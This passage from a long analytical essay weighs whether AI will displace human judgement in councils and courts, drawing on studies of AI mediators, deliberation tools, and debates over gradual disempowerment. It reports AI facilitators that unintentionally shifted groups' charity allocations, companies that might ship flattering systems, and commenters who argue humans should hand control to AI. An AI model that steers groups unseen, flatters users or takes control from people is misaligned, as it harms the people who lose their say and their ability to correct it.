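2. A language model drafted many possible group statements from these opinions.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, judging by that person's opinion.
4. The system counted the predicted rankings as if they were ballots and showed the group the most successful drafts. Its voting rule stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
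5. People ranked these statements themselves and privately wrote criticisms of the winner.
6. The system drafted new statements in the light of the criticisms. People ranked those too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers asked one member of each of 75 groups to write statements, and gave them training and a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. The margin is modest, and the human mediators were amateurs. Speed may matter more than quality, because the machine took seconds where people took minutes, and no council could pay for a mediator at every table of residents.

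Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split four to one scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average. When one person in a group of five joins the majority, the score rises by 40 points, so the average effect is roughly equivalent to that happening in one of every five groups. In 60% of rounds, people said their view had not changed.

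In 75 other groups, people read and rated each other's opinions without a mediator, and agreement did not rise. But these people never talked to one another, so the comparison does not show that the machine does better than a conversation. Views also seemed to converge in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. The private mediation may therefore matter more than whether a person or a machine drafts the statement.

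The researchers also held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. The share who thought the country should try to reduce its number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, while opinions on Brexit did not change. Unlike most citizens' assemblies, this one heard no experts, and the machine does not check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed could agree on a misinformed statement.

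### Scattered facts and disputed values

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI in a live text chat on a task with a right answer. Groups of three strangers had to pick the best of three candidates for an academic job. Each person saw six ratings per candidate, four that everyone had and two that nobody else had. Each person's ratings pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling what its members knew. Groups are often bad at this because they keep returning to facts everyone already has.

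In 92 of the 138 groups, GPT-5 followed the discussion. It could summarise what people had said, prompt a quiet member, or argue for another candidate when the group seemed to be settling too early. It had no access to the ratings or the right answer. With its help, 56.5% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6% without it. The figure was the same whether the AI addressed the whole group or messaged each member privately.

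Part of this gain may come from greater agreement rather than better reasoning. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate, so a group with two correct votes counted as a failure. The odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high with AI. But members also shared more of their private facts about the best candidate when the AI addressed the whole group, an average of 2.3 instead of 1.7.

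A Google DeepMind team got less encouraging results on a question of values. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people discussed in groups of three how to divide real donations among charities. AI facilitators did not significantly increase agreement. They had little room to do so, since a typical group scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its first five-minute discussion.

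The facilitators did affect where the money went. Compared with groups that had no facilitator, groups gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller when the AI followed a set of principles for good discussion, and 3.8 points smaller when it mainly summarised. The transcripts suggest that by restating each proposed split, a facilitator could make one person's unusual proposal look like a natural starting point. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they looked at nine charities, so the exact figures need to be replicated. But nobody had told the AI to favour any charity, and a group that saw only its own discussion could not have noticed the shift.

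Participants liked the AI facilitators, often because they felt more included. But the imbalance between talkative and quiet members did not shrink, and people sent slightly fewer messages than those in groups without AI. A council that judged such a tool by a satisfaction survey would wrongly conclude that it had widened participation.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but together they suggest that AI helps most when people know different facts. A housing plan involves both facts and values. One resident may know that the field floods every February, and an AI facilitator that gets her to mention it improves everyone's reasoning. Once they all know about the flooding, they still have to decide how much the field is worth to them, and the facilitator's summary can sway that decision without correcting anyone's mistake.

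### Who writes the words?

Some critics deny that the Habermas Machine supports deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, compares its users to people isolated in pods who never meet the neighbour they disagree with. The experiments did not measure whether participants came to trust or respect one another. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's related argument that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. A system that searches for the most widely acceptable statement may hide a disagreement that people need to confront.

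The worry that matters most to the displacement argument is that the machine drafts the statements people then agree on. It may write 32 and show participants only a few. In two-thirds of rounds, participants said the final group statement expressed their current view better than the opinion they had written themselves. The discussion may have improved their thinking, or they may have accepted fluent prose that came close enough to their view, much as Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers accepted wrong answers. In the second case, mediation would itself displace judgement, though everyone would feel they had taken part.

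The developers reply that the machine only makes proposals, which people can criticise, revise, approve or reject (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*). The earlier experiments support this reply, because people's criticisms influenced the statements the machine wrote. When the researchers secretly withheld the criticisms from the machine, its revised statements ranked lower than those that took the criticisms into account. The criticisms also increased the weight given to minority opinions. In groups that began divided, the minority made up 29% of members on average, and its opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% after the criticisms.

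This is a good reply for five attentive people who have each just written a paragraph, but it is weaker in other conditions. People can reject only the drafts they see, and the second model selects those. If it predicts poorly for residents who write in a second language, it may discard the statement they would have ranked first. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest letting people see and correct the model's predictions. Ranking also would not reveal the kind of steering that Parisi and colleagues found, which appeared only when they compared many groups.

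Human mediators also draft text, and a committee's secretary has always had some power over what is recorded as agreed. But a secretary's bias affects only one committee, whereas a single model could draft for every council in the country and introduce the same bias each time.

Checking is also harder in large groups, because nobody can compare one statement with a thousand opinions. Tessler and colleagues propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten, finding common ground at each table, and then merging the tables' statements in stages that residents can inspect. This would give people something short enough to criticise, but mediation strengthens their judgement only as long as they keep objecting to the drafts. Few of Habermolt's users ever corrected what their AI representatives wrote, and residents at the end of a long evening might likewise approve a draft without objecting.

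### Mapping disagreement with Polis

On Polis, an open-source website for consultations, participants write short statements themselves and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's. The software treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, such as 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It places people with similar rows close together on a map and sorts all participants into opinion groups. It then shows which statements divide the groups and which win support in all of them.

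Suppose half of a town's residents agree with "Keep the field" and half disagree, but both groups agree with "Build on the old car park first". An ordinary poll about the field would show only the split. Polis would also show the agreement about the car park, an option that a resident suggested and the council may not have considered.

The best-documented public use comes from Taiwan, where in 2015 vTaiwan, which brings citizens and officials together to discuss new laws, used Polis to consult people about Uber, whose drivers were competing with licensed taxis. The map showed camps for and against the company, but people in both supported fair rules for everyone, including registration of private cars that carry passengers. Organisers took these points into talks with Uber, taxi drivers and officials, and the government adopted similar regulations. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled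 Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) praises the system's openness, since participants could watch the opinion groups form as they voted.

Polis has a limitation that the Habermas Machine avoids. Its votes show that people disagree but not why, and participants cannot reply to each other's reasons on the site. In Taiwan, people argued and bargained afterwards, in meetings.

### BCause and DemocraticReflection

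Two other tools are meant to preserve the reasons people give. In *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026) describe how they extended both tools with European civic organisations. They started with workshops in which 35 people explained what made deliberation difficult.

BCause is an online forum that arranges a debate as questions, positions, and arguments for and against each position, rather like the shared structure that Engelbart imagined in 1962. Its new feature turns a recorded meeting into this format. AI picks out the positions and arguments from the transcript, and a human organiser corrects them, then checks that they fit into the existing online debate. People who missed the meeting can continue the debate from where it stopped.

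The software can also group similar arguments and write a policy recommendation from each group, with links back to what people said. This leaves more of the weighing to the software, because writing a recommendation requires deciding which arguments matter most. An analyst can use the links to check the wording against the transcript, but the links don't ensure that anyone does.

DemocraticReflection lets audiences at live events record their reactions by tapping cards on their phones while the speakers talk. AI compares the reactions with a transcript and suggests questions to the chair. At a Brussels think tank's panel on regulating AI, with four experts and an audience of 25, many people tapped "It will not work" when the speakers discussed a proposed law on AI liability. The software also detected unease about using data that communities had produced, and suggested asking whether relying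 on such data was ethical. The chair put the question to the panel.

A chair watching four speakers could easily have missed that unease, so this is a convincing example of augmentation. De Liddo and colleagues show that the tools can work in real meetings, but they do not compare those meetings with similar ones held without the tools, so they cannot say whether the tools improved anyone's reasoning.

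### Forethought's proposals

Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society might prepare for advanced AI, has more ambitious plans for improving "epistemics", meaning how people work out what is true and what to do. Its paper *AI tools for collective epistemics* proposes provenance tracing, which would let anyone who sees a claim find out at once where it came from and how robust it is. A resident who reads that a new estate will add only 40 cars an hour could discover that the figure comes from a survey the developer paid for. Forethought also proposes AI systems that avoid even ambiguously misleading statements. It has sketched forecasting tools that would give ordinary people carefully reasoned probabilities, and tools that would help them reflect on a decision before making it.

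To reason better with AI, groups would need it to be better at finding things out and would need to trust its findings to the right degree. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* treats these as separate areas of work. People can miss the benefit of a good forecasting system by trusting it too little, or let it replace their own judgement by trusting it too much. One suggested remedy is an independent organisation that evaluates how truthful popular AI systems are.

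According to Forethought's *AI for epistemics*, AI could make the world more confusing without anyone intending it to, and malicious actors could use it to disrupt people's understanding. Feedback loops could then greatly amplify a good or bad start. For example, people who reason well are more likely to choose reliable tools, which help them reason better still, while people misled by one system may reject the evidence-checker that would have corrected them.

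Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* predicts that as AI takes over more research and development, anyone willing to spend enough on computing will be able to build strong versions of these tools quickly. That would remove one obstacle to augmentation, but it would also help a developer build an evidence-checker slightly biased towards developers, and residents would need a way to distinguish it from an impartial one.

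### Do institutions use them?

In a review published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in May 2026, Weinberg argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist and that politics and bureaucracy are holding them back. The findings of Parisi and colleagues suggest that Weinberg overestimates the tools, but Weinberg's account of the institutions is persuasive. Most public bodies lack staff who can evaluate deliberation software, and they often waive their right to audit it or use that right badly. Such software also has no established international standard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has the most developed methods for evaluating public deliberation, but Weinberg still lists certification of the AI tools as work to be done.

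The projects are also few. The OECD's collection of deliberations by representative groups of citizens has just under 300 examples from 1986 to 2019, almost all without AI. More recently, Fort Collins, a city in Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land, and California's state government has used it in an online consultation on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. In both cases AI helped officials understand what residents had written. That is valuable, but it is closer to what the English councils' summarising tools do than to residents reasoning with one another.

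Weinberg calls public and charitable funding for AI in democracy "modest and fragmented" and gives no total. The new features of BCause and DemocraticReflection came from one of five EU-funded projects on AI and democracy. Ordinary government software is easier to justify, because a planning tool that halves assessment time saves enough staff hours to cover its cost. A tool that helps 4,000 residents argue well gives officials more to read and answer, and its benefits do not appear in the department's budget.

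Ordinary tools also have legal force from the first day, because officials use them to make binding decisions, whereas deliberation usually produces advice. When a planning officer accepts the software's recommendation to refuse a loft conversion, the family cannot build it. *The Algorithmic Hand* (Peixoto, 2025) reports that the UK government has adopted Parlex, a tool that uses MPs' past contributions to predict how they are likely to respond to a proposed policy. Officials can use the predictions to prepare for a debate in Parliament, or to drop a proposal before MPs can consider it.

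Taiwan's rules on Uber are the clearest case of these tools helping to change a binding decision, though Polis was one part of a process that also relied on meetings and willing officials. That case dates from 2015, before modern language models. The Habermas Machine's assembly was an experiment with no power over policy, and De Liddo and colleagues report no law or budget that changed because of their tools. Weinberg describes how Fort Collins and California used AI to read responses, but does not identify a decision that changed as a result.

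Deliberation without AI has had the same difficulty. Peixoto points out that Ireland's celebrated citizens' assembly on abortion, with 99 randomly selected members, had force only once voters approved the change in a referendum. Governments elsewhere have often chosen the recommendations they already liked. Using AI may also discourage citizens from taking part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) discusses a survey of 1,850 Germans, who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was helping to run it.

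Peixoto doubts that finding common ground is the main problem. Most Americans support background checks for all gun buyers, yet Congress has not required them. He wants AI to help people act on what they agree about, for instance by identifying which legislators might change their minds and when a budget vote is close. No such system exists at scale, and he accepts that wealthier opponents could build one first. He also insists that organisers should make the tactical decisions themselves, because that is how people learn to organise. For example, residents trying to save a local field might succeed by phoning whichever councillor an app told them to, but still not know how to run their next campaign without it.

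## Would people notice and resist, or would well-behaved AI prevent the loss?

Residents who campaign to save a field have noticed a decision they dislike, worked out who is responsible and organised against it. If people reacted to displacement the same way, the argument's prediction could fail even if its account of incentives is right.

### Would societies push back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe only feedback that makes the risk worse. For example, a company grows rich from AI, lobbies for weaker rules and grows richer still. Kulveit's group and Kasirzadeh say little about the opposite feedback, in which people's losses anger them and lead to strikes, new laws or a change of government.

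People also react to what they expect. If enough depositors believe a bank is about to fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Jedlička thinks predictions about AI could have the reverse effect, because people who expect to lose their influence may act in time to keep it. He uses "social singularity" for the point where such reactions are strong enough to change how companies develop AI or how governments control it.

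His historical examples include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing rioters, who attacked threshing machines in the early 1830s. He concedes that the direct effects of these protests were often short-lived. But many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise, as Hollywood's writers did when they demanded rules on AI in their 2023 strike.

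Jedlička also expects countries to diverge. The European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and China's Communist Party can hold back a technology it finds disruptive. Divergence could weaken the premise that the loss is hard to reverse, since a country that no longer had anyone able to judge planning cases could learn from one that did.

The critique makes smooth disempowerment less plausible, but Jedlička does not claim that resistance would succeed. He accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before any unrest.

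People also need leverage to resist. The writers' strike hurt the studios because they needed scripts. If AI could have written scripts that audiences liked as much, the strike would have saved the studios money. People can therefore resist most effectively early on, when they have the least to object to. But an early law can last a long time. Most of Britain's railways still use the track width that Parliament chose in the Gauge Act of 1846. Jedlička cites the act as a case of one political decision steering a whole industry.

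The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that people could agree on limits. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he argues that stopping everyone from using AI would be much harder than pausing its development, and people have already failed to pause it. His argument is strong for firms that compete across borders but weaker for courts and planning departments, because a parliament can require a human judge or officer to decide certain cases without waiting for other countries to do the same.

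### Signs of resistance in 2026

The public noticed AI in autumn 2026. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, describes how safety concerns took over the debate in September, after a security incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. By Sinha's count, safety concerns have taken over the debate at least once a year since 2023, when an open letter called for a pause on the largest AI experiments. But public attention has tended to fade.

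On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents mainly complained about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

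These votes support Jedlička's claim that people will organise, but they are weak evidence that people would resist displacement, because someone can vote against a data centre and still ask a chatbot how to vote on other issues. The measures restrict building in particular places and do not limit what councils or companies do with AI. They could still slow substitution if they made computing scarcer and AI more expensive. The campaigners might also take up other complaints about AI later. Jedlička observes that when companies lay people off, the true cause matters less politically than what the public blames.

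The UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, came closer to the subject on 30 November, when he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that covers human oversight, among other things. Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human direction, and by that standard a planning department whose officers approve every recommendation within seconds would still be under human control. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), he has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, so his call does not yet require any British institution to change what it does.

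People seem to resist the visible effects of AI, such as a building or a water bill. The displacement of human judgement is harder to see, because councils still meet and officers still sign off decisions. Few respondents opted out when Greater Cambridge's planners used AI to analyse their comments, but they had little reason to object because the tool left the decision to people.

### Could trustworthy advisers prevent the loss?

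AI could help people notice the loss of judgement. A councillor who suspected that planning officers were no longer making their own decisions could have an AI system examine a year of their cases. It might report that the officers had approved nearly every AI recommendation within a minute, and suggest which kinds of case they should decide without AI.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, applies this idea to the most powerful people. Suppose developers have solved alignment, so that AI systems do what their users want and tell them the truth. The presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies could ask their AI systems where events were heading. If they learned that they were about to lose power, they would have strong reason to make a deal, and they are few enough to do so. The notes estimate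 that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

This is a good objection to the claim that humanity as a whole would lose control. But the displacement argument only requires most people to lose their influence, even if presidents keep theirs. According to the notes, this could happen without anyone setting out to seize power.

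Ordinary people could have AI advisers too. Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, thinks this would help only slightly, because companies and governments would have AI systems of their own. At present, a resident who takes a large company to court faces human lawyers, whom a clever opponent can sometimes outwit. If both sides rely on AI, the company can pay for a more capable model and more computing time. Its AI systems also share a single aim, while those of residents serve many people who want different things. Kulveit concludes that people would also need a state that protected their influence.

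Competition can push people out of decisions even when their AI advisers are equally good. Suppose two property developers each have a perfectly obedient AI system. One checks every purchase herself, while the other lets his system bid for land as soon as it comes up for sale. She keeps losing sites to him, and if she asked her AI what to do, an honest adviser would tell her to stop checking. Mowshowitz expects individuals, companies and governments to hand over decisions in the same way, because their rivals have.

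*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that she loses nothing important. Her AI system makes the purchases, but she keeps the profits and can still tell it to stop. That seems right for someone who only wants to make money, because her wishes are easy to state in advance. The argument is less convincing for a town, where residents often work out what they want by arguing about it.

Advice also doesn't help if people don't want to hear it. Governments have had clear scientific advice about climate change for decades and have acted on it slowly. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* itself considers a future in which AI companies stop offering truthful systems because customers prefer flattery and honest answers embarrass the companies. Claude's users approved of potentially disempowering conversations, which makes this worry more credible. But people catch AI systems that lie about checkable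 facts, so companies have a reason to train for honesty, and that honesty may carry over to questions nobody can check.

In a reply to the notes, Kulveit asks whom a government's AI adviser would serve. If it serves the government as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever the institution's interests require. If it serves the president personally, the country has moved towards dictatorship. According to the notes, officials would see the first problem coming and change the system's goals. They might, but only if they still understood the work well enough to know what to change.

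### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's Model Spec, which publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave, is a test of how far developers' promises go. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the 29 October version rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. It treats faithfulness as the foundation, and instructions as ordinarily the clearest sign of what people value.

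If a resident asks for help with her comment on a housing plan, these values fit together well. A model that respects her agency could ask what she thinks before it writes anything. But the values may conflict if the council asks the same model to predict residents' opinions so that the council can skip the consultation. Faithfulness to the council is a reason to do the work, while concern for human agency might be a reason to warn the council that residents would lose their say. A list of values does not settle which should take priority when the people losing their say are not the ones giving the instructions.

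One could test this by giving the model a hundred such requests from imaginary councils and counting how often it raised the point. Even a perfect score would have limited value, because a council could read the warning and carry on. The Model Spec covers what models do, so OpenAI could follow it completely and still sell them to organisations that want fewer people making decisions.

### Will the change be slow?

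In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform society much as electricity and the internet did. They expect its effects to unfold over decades, and they reject treating AI as a separate species that may soon become superintelligent. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work.

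They separate the invention of a method from its use. In Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, language models are an invention, and a code editor built on them is a product, which someone has to design. Individuals then start using the product, for example to make simple apps, and people and organisations adapt how they live and work only after that. Each stage takes time, and a model's high test score doesn't show that a product based on it is useful. By this reasoning, a model that can assess a loft conversion today might take many years to change how England decides planning cases.

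Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the subject in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which stresses that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. They were turning the essay into a book due in 2027. In November 2026, Lee Vinsel's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* described people's adoption of generative AI as so ordinary it was boring.

The rapid growth in AI-led work at Anthropic suggests that some institutions can adapt quickly. But Anthropic can change its procedures without holding a public inquiry, so its experience is weak evidence of how fast a court or a council will change.

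Some critics accept the slow timetable but doubt that it answers the main question. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reads Narayanan and Kapoor as allowing that AI could eventually substitute for people in much of what they do, in which case "normal" seems the wrong word. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the disagreement depends entirely on whether AI will be able to do everything people can do, and better. That is too simple for the displacement argument, because an organisation can replace a person with something worse if it is cheap enough, or keep a person whose work AI could do better if the law or its customers insist.

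A slow change gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concludes that most work on the problem can wait, because people will understand it better as it develops and will have better AI to help them. Mowshowitz also thinks it could be worth asking an aligned AI for a solution, but warns that some steps may be irreversible by then. Training is the clearest example for human judgement, because organisations that stop hiring juniors may notice the harm only when their experienced staff retire. Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable would therefore make displacement easier to prevent, but only if people acted before the damage was obvious.

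### Ownership, redistribution and votes

People who no longer earn wages could still own the machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if AI systems earn nothing, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. The state could tax AI, give everyone a sum to invest, and legally allow them to spend only the returns. Citizens would then have an income without the state having to decide each year to pay them.

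Beren Millidge replies to this kind of argument in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024) with the example of landed aristocrats, which Kulveit and colleagues take from him. The aristocrats lost their dominance within one or two centuries, even though they owned most of the capital. Industrialists needed a great deal of money to build factories and railways, so the aristocrats should have been able to demand most of the profit.

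Part of the reason was that wealth took a new form. Factories and railways could grow much faster than farms, and the people who understood them were mostly newcomers. Investing in everything, as people now try to do with index funds, might not have protected an aristocrat, because such funds hold shares of established companies, while much of the growth in a period of upheaval comes from new ones. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, published on the economist Philip Trammell's website, gives a recent example. When the essay appeared, an ordinary American pension plan could not invest directly in the AI company xAI, but the sultan of Oman could.

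Owners also struggle to claim all the value their capital creates. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield, so he could charge the tenant nearly all the surplus. But he did not know what a factory on the same land would earn, so the industrialist kept much of the profit and invested it.

Even a small loss adds up over many rounds of investment. If the original owners' share of all wealth fell by 1% in each round, they would still have 90% of their original share after 10 rounds, but only half after 69. If it fell by 10% each time, they would have 35% left after 10 rounds. Millidge thinks the real loss per round is far larger than 1%, and that faster growth would make the rounds shorter. The owners might still get richer throughout, because they would hold a shrinking share of a much larger economy.

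But the aristocrats lost their share to other people. For humanity as a whole to lose its share to AI, AI systems would have to own property or control it independently. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that competition gives people no reason to let them own property, since a person can let an AI system make money without supervision and still keep the money. Millidge himself sees little direct economic incentive to build fully independent AI agents, and wants people to prevent such agents from emerging. In another post, *Dos Capital*, Mowshowitz asks why anyone should assume that people would keep ownership in a world full of more capable machines.

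Millidge's last reason is more relevant to human judgement, because it doesn't depend on AI owning anything. Shareholders have little control over the companies they own, because managers know far more about the business and someone with shares in a thousand companies has no time to study any of them. If AI ran those companies, the gap would widen. Kulveit compares such owners to the British monarch, in whose name the tax authority still collects revenue. Medieval kings had a large say in setting and spending taxes, but Charles III has almost none. Another commenter on the notes objects that kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side executed Charles I, and a later revolt drove out James II. The comparison therefore shows that an owner can lose power while keeping the title, but not that this happens unnoticed.

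In the discussion of Millidge's essay on the internet forum LessWrong, one reader points out that the heirs of Europe's nobility are still rich on average. Others reply that this counts only the families who kept their position. Both remarks are about wealth, and Millidge is fairly optimistic about that. He thinks people would probably live much better than they do now during a transition lasting decades or centuries, and that their political power would outlast their economic power.

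Votes might also protect people. A commenter on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues asks what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that voters were starving while the economy built golden statues for AI. Probably nothing would if elections still worked, which is a strong reason to doubt that people in a democracy would become absolutely disempowered. Relative disempowerment is harder to campaign against, because voters with comfortable incomes have less reason to be angry that they have no say in what the economy builds.

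Kulveit replies that these remedies shift the burden to the state, since taxation and property both rely on it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* counters that property already relies on the state, and that people with capital would not need state payments. But even if ownership and redistribution worked perfectly, they would protect people's incomes better than their say in decisions. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes a description of the best case as a richer, more unequal, unchanging Norway, where nearly everyone lives well but people without much capital have no chance of affecting the wider world.

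### Is the starting point too flattering?

The argument assumes that people have influence to lose. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded to the paper by asking when humans were ever in control. Mowshowitz replies that no single person or group was, but that people's combined preferences, though unequally weighted, have shaped events more than anything else. When institutions failed people badly enough, people could usually replace them.

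Some evidence supports Cowen's doubt. In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When most citizens disagreed with rich people or organised interest groups, the citizens generally lost. But Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about 90% of these policies. Middle-income people therefore often got what they wanted, though perhaps because the rich wanted it too.

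People's reasoning may also have been declining before AI could have affected it much. The US National Center for Education Statistics reports that 28% of American adults had low literacy on an international test of adult skills in 2023, up from 19% in 2017. Most of that period came before ChatGPT, so AI is unlikely to be the main cause.

If human institutions already reason badly, society loses less by replacing them. A system that predicted everyone's opinion might serve the residents who never attend planning hearings better than the hearings do. People designed Robodebt and defended it for years against good legal advice. In a department that behaves this way, an AI system that followed the law would be an improvement.

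The same failings can also be a reason not to replace human judgement with AI. An institution that is bad at noticing its own mistakes will also be bad at choosing an AI system and at noticing the system's mistakes. The officials who ignored the ruling against Robodebt could just as easily have ignored evidence that an AI system was wrong. Weak institutions therefore have the most to gain from good AI but are the least able to judge whether the system they bought is good.

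The objection does weaken one part of the displacement argument, because AI can't take much influence from people who have hardly any. But even a little influence can still matter. Robodebt ended because a recipient could take the government to court and force it to defend its method. Replacing a flawed institution with software that nobody could challenge in this way would remove the means of correction along with the flaws.

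### Would displacement be bad?

Some people would welcome the loss of human control. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes humans as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and suggests that refusing to hand over control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake. It compares leaving people in charge to letting a ten-year-old make big decisions. In *Against Democracy* (2016), which is not about AI, the philosopher Jason Brennan argues more generally that people have a right to competent government because governments impose their decisions by force. A defendant would rightly object to an ignorant jury, and by the same reasoning a family could object to an incompetent planning committee if a better decision-maker were available.

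Matthew Barnett, commenting on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, suggests that gradual and peaceful human disempowerment could be good from an impartial point of view, just as few people now regret the aristocracy's decline, though it was bad for aristocrats. A similar comment on Millidge's essay adds that AI agents might deserve to inherit the future as much as human children do. One reader jokingly replied by asking for all the commenter's belongings, since the commenter could always learn to value the new owner's happiness. The reader's serious point was that the new rulers might not care about the people who gave up power to them.

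The comparison with aristocrats also assumes that AI systems have interests. If they have no experiences, nobody benefits from their success as ordinary people benefited from the aristocrats' decline. The careers charity 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia, and that humanity might choose to hand control to successors it considered worthy. It is more worried that people would hand over control unintentionally, perhaps to systems with no conscious experience.

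In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill asked whether good outcomes are enough for the people being ruled. He imagined a perfect despot of "superhuman mental activity managing the entire affairs of a mentally passive people". Mill thought that even if this ruler made no mistakes, people would stop thinking about anything beyond their private lives, because their thoughts would have no effect. He objected partly to a bad outcome, since he believed their minds and morals would suffer. An advocate of AI rule could answer that people might develop their minds in other ways, such as through science or friendship.

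Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) supports an objection to benevolent AI that does not depend on what happens to people's minds. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master isn't free, even if he can do as he likes all day, because he depends on the master staying kind. People who could not overrule a benevolent AI would be in a similar position, because they would depend on the system and on whoever could retrain it. Danaher's standard, that people must be able to take part in public decisions and understand them, also counts against such a system, however good its decisions are.

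These reasons don't apply equally to every decision. Few people would feel less free if software set the timing of traffic lights, because nearly everyone wants the same thing from them and a bad setting soon becomes obvious. But when the decision is whether to build on a field, residents disagree about what they should want, and the losers have more reason to accept the result if they had a chance to persuade the others. A more accurate decision-maker helps less here, because people must also decide what counts as a good decision.

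It also matters whether people can take decisions back from AI. Voters would still be governing themselves if they gave planning decisions to an AI system for five years and kept enough trained officers to resume the work. If they let the officers go, their grandchildren would live under an arrangement they had not chosen and might have no practical way to end.

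## What observations would support or undermine the argument?

Two councils could use the same planning software and accept 98% of its recommendations, yet give their residents very different amounts of influence. Officers in one council read each case, agree with the software because it is usually right, and get its rules changed when residents object. Officers in the other have forty cases a day and approve whatever the software recommends. An inspector would find the same job titles, signatures and council votes in both.

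The amount of AI an institution uses isn't decisive evidence either. A council that used AI for every application, but debated its policies in public each year and changed the software accordingly, could give residents more influence than a council that used no AI and ignored them.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that influence is hard to measure, partly because nobody has an outside reference point for how well a society serves its members, but they propose indicators for the economy, culture and politics. Little direct research existed when they wrote. A year later, *Who's in Charge?* still described its study of Claude conversations as the first large-scale one of its kind.

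### Indicators for the economy

Kulveit and colleagues want statisticians to report AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital. Labour's share is already available, but it can fall for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher rents. A separate figure would show how much of labour's loss had gone to AI.

Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, made such an estimate for the United States. They imagine that every AI data centre and laboratory stands on an island, which sells AI services, builds new models, and imports electricity and labour. In 2025 the island produced $110 billion of model training and $164 billion of services, and imported about $23 billion of inputs, so its GDP was roughly $250 billion. That is similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines, and a little under 1% of US GDP. The estimate is rough because they had to assume, for example,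 that computing power is split equally between developing models and running them.

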